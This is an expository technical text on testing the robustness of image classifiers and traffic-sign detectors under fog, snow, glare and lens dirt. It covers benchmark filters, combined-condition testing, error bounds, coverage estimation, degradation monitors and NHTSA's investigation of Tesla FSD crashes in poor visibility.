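At high strengths, the generated image sometimes no longer shows the object. Dünkel and colleagues had people label a set of generated images and used the labels to test automatic filters. Earlier work had used CLIP to check whether an image still matched a caption naming the class. The filter from Dünkel and colleagues combines four scores. Two compare the image with captions, and two compare it with the clear version of the same picture, using CLIP and DINOv2. The filter discards an image if at least two scores fall below their thresholds.

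| Filter | Bad images removed | Good images wrongly removed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and caption only | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| Four scores | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The images that the CLIP filter wrongly removed tended to be hard ones, so the remaining test was too easy and understated the drop in the classifier's accuracy. Without any filter, the test was too hard, because some images were impossible to classify correctly.

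Even the better filter leaves too many bad images to measure small error rates accurately. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated images no longer show the right sign. The filter removes 88 of them, along with 108 good images, which leaves 12 bad images among 804. If the detector is wrong on 2% of the good images and counts as wrong on all the bad ones, its measured error is 3.5% instead of 2%. People still have to check the images that remain.

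The generator affects the score even in clear conditions. ResNet50 correctly classified 68% of the clear images generated from plain captions, and 74% after the researchers tuned the captions to match ImageNet. The fair baseline is therefore the generated clear image rather than the original photograph, as with the compression in video generators.

Dünkel and colleagues also searched for the generated images most similar to particular OOD-CV photographs and found convincing matches. This shows that the benchmark contains some realistic images, but not that they occur in realistic proportions or that a classifier fails equally often on generated images and real photographs.

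| Test set | Source of the images | Strength of the condition | Clear version of the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Photographs with simple effects | Five levels without a unit | Yes, the original photograph |
| CNS-Bench | Image generator | Continuous, without a unit | Yes, also generated |
| ACDC | Real driving | Not adjustable | Yes, taken at another time |
| OOD-CV-v2 | Real photographs, with pasted occlusions | Adjustable only for occlusion | Only for the pasted occlusions |

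### Auditing labels and combining conditions

To check labels, the team should crop the signs from a random sample of altered images and ask people to write down what each sign shows, without telling them the label. The AI judges in Ruck and colleagues' experiment also rejected a few real photographs, so the sample should include some unaltered crops to measure how often the team's own reviewers misread a sign.

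Conditions that are harmless alone can cause failures together. In fog with 200 metres of visibility, a sign 80 metres away keeps about 30% of its contrast. If a greasy film on the lens leaves 70% of the contrast and the detector needs at least 25%, the detector passes tests with the fog or the film alone. It fails with both, because only 21% of the contrast is left.

Six factors at three levels each give 729 combinations, too many to photograph. But about a dozen well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of levels from different factors at least once, because each combination contains 15 pairs. Software testers have long used such designs. These designs can miss a failure that needs three particular conditions at once, so the team should add the combinations it expects to be common, such as falling snow with a dirty lens and snow on the sign.

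Real photographs of most combinations of conditions will be scarce. The team can simulate them, but it should label the results as simulated and not assume that the gap between simulation and reality is the same as for each condition alone.

### Conditions left out of training

A team can test for unforeseen conditions by leaving some conditions out of training and testing on them. The test is informative only if the omitted condition is really different from those used in training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with various simple operations, none of them a blur, and tested them on motion blur. Operations that moved the picture helped a lot, but colour changes did not help. Training overlaid several altered copies of each picture, as AugMix does, and overlaid shifted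 copies look much like motion blur.

They then measured this similarity. Let h(x) be the list of numbers in the last hidden layer of a classifier trained without the special operations. They describe an operation t by how much it changes those numbers on average:

f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)].

The distance between a training method and a test effect is then

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − f̄‖,

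where a runs over 100,000 random alterations from the training method and f̄ is the average of f over random versions of the test effect. The minimum means that only the most similar training alteration counts.

Mintun and colleagues trained a classifier with each of the 512 subsets of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 test effects, classifiers whose training came closer to the effect usually made fewer errors, with a rank correlation between distance and error above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies so much between ordinary pictures.

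Training on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) kept the error on noisy images low until almost none of the training images contained noise. This suggests that even a small share of training images with realistic wet snow could help the sign detector considerably.

Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on new test sets built from effects as unlike ImageNet-C's as possible, although some still beat ordinary training. Part of these methods' success on ImageNet-C had come from their similarity to its effects.

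This makes it hard to judge whether hand-specified or learned models generalize better to conditions they omit. In Wong and Kolter's experiment, the learned model beat AugMix on three effects that neither had trained on. But the learned model's generator had trained on motion blur, and one of the three new effects was also a blur.

Zhao and colleagues found that neither kind of model helped with unfamiliar shapes and poses in real photographs. They tried style transfer, in which a network repaints one picture in the style of another, and strong hand-specified operations whose results were blended with the original image. Neither method can show a car from a side missing from the training photographs, so this failure is consistent with what Mintun and colleagues found.

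The evidence for learned models is better when the condition is not left out. Ruck and colleagues report that Gupta and colleagues compared analytical effects, unpaired translation and style transfer for training detectors on driving images, and that style transfer gave the best results in real bad weather. They also cite a study in which scenes from the image generator Midjourney improved detection in real bad weather, while simple overlays helped little or made it worse. Neither comparison tests omitted conditions, and simple overlays are a weak baseline.

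On this evidence, the variety of the changes applied to training images probably matters more than whether people wrote them or a network learned them. A team could check this for its own detector by building a hand-specified model and a learned model of fog, rain and lens dirt, training one network with each, and testing both networks on real snow. It should then repeat the experiment with a different condition left out, because snow might happen to resemble one model's images more than the other's.

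### Adding up the possible error

The results of these tests can be combined into a limit on the total error. Let p be the share of sign encounters in use whose conditions the team's models cover, and e the detector's error on simulated images of those conditions. Let g be the gap to reality, meaning how much higher the error is on real images of the same conditions. If u is the error in conditions that no model covers, the total is

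p(e + g) + (1 − p)u.

Nobody has measured u, so the safe choice is its highest possible value, 1. This gives

total error ≤ p(e + g) + (1 − p).

With p = 0.98, e = 0.02 and g = 0.03, the limit is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.069. A detector that is wrong on 2% of simulated images could therefore be wrong on almost 7% of real signs. The simulated error contributes about 2.0 percentage points to this limit, the gap between simulation and reality contributes about 2.9, and the conditions without a model contribute 2.0.

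Raising p by one point, to 0.99, lowers the limit by 0.95 points, because it moves one encounter in a hundred from an assumed error of 100% to an error of 5%. Reducing g by one point lowers the limit by 0.98 points. The gains are nearly equal, so the team should work on whichever is easier to improve. Perfecting the detector on simulated images helps less, because the limit would still be 0.049 with e = 0.

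The limit is pessimistic because a detector will read some signs correctly even in conditions that nobody modelled. If u were 0.4, the total would be 0.057, and one more percentage point of coverage would lower the total by only 0.35 percentage points.

If the team has real photographs of every modelled condition, it doesn't need e and g separately, because their sum is the error on those photographs. Uncertainty in that measurement makes the limit uncertain too. With 25 errors on 500 signs, the true error could be as high as 7.3%, which raises the limit to about 0.09. The gap g matters most for conditions and combinations without real photographs, where the team has to guess it from other conditions.

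The test images also have to reflect how often each setting occurs. If the simulated tests use every fog density equally often but most real fog is light, e will be too high. A team that tests mainly in light fog will get an e that is too low for a foggy valley. Errors also come in clusters, so an uncovered share of 2% over a year could consist of a few winter days when wet snow covers nearly every sign.

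### Why coverage is hard to measure

p depends on how often the car meets conditions that are not on the team's list. The team can estimate p by recording ordinary drives and having people mark each sign encounter as covered or not. If 20 of 1,000 independent encounters show something that no model produces, the estimate is p = 0.98, with a 95% interval from about 0.969 to 0.988. The error limit then lies between 0.062 and 0.079, if e and g are known exactly.

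Sampling error is easier to handle than errors in judging which pictures the models cover. A reviewer may mark a picture as covered because it shows snow and the team has a snow model, even though the model can't produce that kind of snow. Wong and Kolter's approximation error gives a more objective test, since it measures how closely the model can reproduce the photograph. But it requires a clear photograph of the same scene, and p then depends on how large an error the team accepts.

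The estimate also applies only to the places and seasons in the sample, so a thousand encounters on lowland roads in October provide almost no information about a mountain pass in February.

A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing, can estimate how much is missing from the record. The team sorts its encounters into kinds of condition and counts the kinds that occurred exactly once. If there are 15 of these among 10,000 independent encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 15 in 10,000. The result depends on how finely the team divides the kinds, and it doesn't apply to regions where nobody has driven. Still, if new kinds keep turning up once each, the list of kinds is far from complete.

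### How much a failure-free test proves

Suppose the detector reads 300 independent signs in real snow without a mistake. If its true failure rate were q, the chance of this would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when q is 0.00994. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but it can't rule out a rate of one failure in 150 signs. The same calculation applies to a label audit that finds no mistakes in 300 images.

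As a rule of thumb, n successes without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n. To show that the detector fails less than once in 10,000 signs, a team needs 30,000 independent successes, or about 47,000 trials if one of them fails. The trials also have to come from the condition being tested, since 300 successes on ordinary drives may include only three signs in fog. Strictly speaking, the team also has to restart the count after a software update.

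Simulation can produce a million trials overnight. These trials make the estimate of e more precise but add no information about g or p.

A large fleet does not remove the problem either. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quotes a Tesla post saying that the company's fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. The post concluded that Tesla's driver-assistance system can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". NHTSA has asked Tesla whether that is accurate.

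The arithmetic doesn't support this claim. Half a million miles every 3.5 minutes is about 75 billion miles a year, so a condition that occurs once in a billion miles would come up about 75 times a year. Even if the system were driving all 75 times and were recorded responding correctly each time, its failure rate in that condition could still be as high as 4%. Mileage alone also doesn't show whether a person or the system was driving, what the visibility was, or whether the response was right.

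### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

Since no list of conditions is complete, a car also needs a monitor to flag when its detector may be unreliable. The monitor scores how unfamiliar or degraded each camera image is. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the car slows down, stops or hands control to the driver. The score can come from the detector's own confidence, from the distance between the image's features and those of the training images, or from a separate network trained to recognise fog, glare and dirt.

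If a monitor catches 80% of the encounters that no model covers, and the car then behaves safely, the error limit in the example falls from 0.069 to 0.053. But the monitor also raises false alarms, say in 1% of covered encounters. If 200 of 10,000 encounters are uncovered, it gives 160 correct alarms and 98 false ones. If only 10 are uncovered, it gives 8 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Drivers will probably start to ignore such a monitor, and engineers will be tempted to raise the alarm threshold.

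All three kinds of score have known weaknesses. Classifiers are often confident when they are wrong, as Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' results in heavy snow suggest. Feature distances can mislead, as they did with the almost black night scenes in Ruck and colleagues' tests. A network trained on examples of fog and glare may not react to a kind of obstruction that its training images lacked.

Snow on a sign is especially hard for a monitor to detect. A lump over one digit barely changes the whole frame, so the monitor should also check the cropped sign. This works only if the detector finds the sign, because otherwise there is no crop.

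An alarm must also come early enough to act on. At 72 km/h a car covers 20 metres per second. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, a stopped car ahead comes into view 2.5 seconds before impact. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 33 metres, which leaves 0.8 seconds for the driver to react. The monitor therefore has to recognise the fog and slow the car down before anything appears, because signs of trouble in detecting the stopped car would come too late.

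### The US investigation of Tesla

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has examined such a monitor in ordinary traffic. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, relying only on cameras. Tesla began to move away from radar in mid-2021 and developed a system to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility.

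NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of a similar kind, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

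Glare, fog and dust would be on any team's list of conditions, so the crashes are evidence of a monitor that failed in conditions its makers could have foreseen, not of a gap in the list. They don't show how often the monitor fails, because investigators started from crashes and didn't count drives on which it worked. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that some may have gone unreported.

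Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By the company's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. On the day NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it opened an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. In the document opening that analysis, NHTSA raised concerns about the monitor both before and after the update and added six incidents for study. CBT News, in *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, called the move to an engineering analysis a key step that could lead to a recall.

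In its letter of July 2026, NHTSA asked which conditions the monitor cannot recognise, how much time passes between the first obstruction, the alert and the handover, and how many correct and false alarms the monitor produced in testing. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training and test data contained. Any team could use the same questions to examine how well its own monitor works.

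NHTSA also asked about the trade-off between missed and false alarms. In 2024, Tesla changed the warning for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asked why and requested any safety tests. The agency also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the monitor missed more real hazards as a result.

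Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the false alarms. NHTSA has not announced a recall or closed the investigation.
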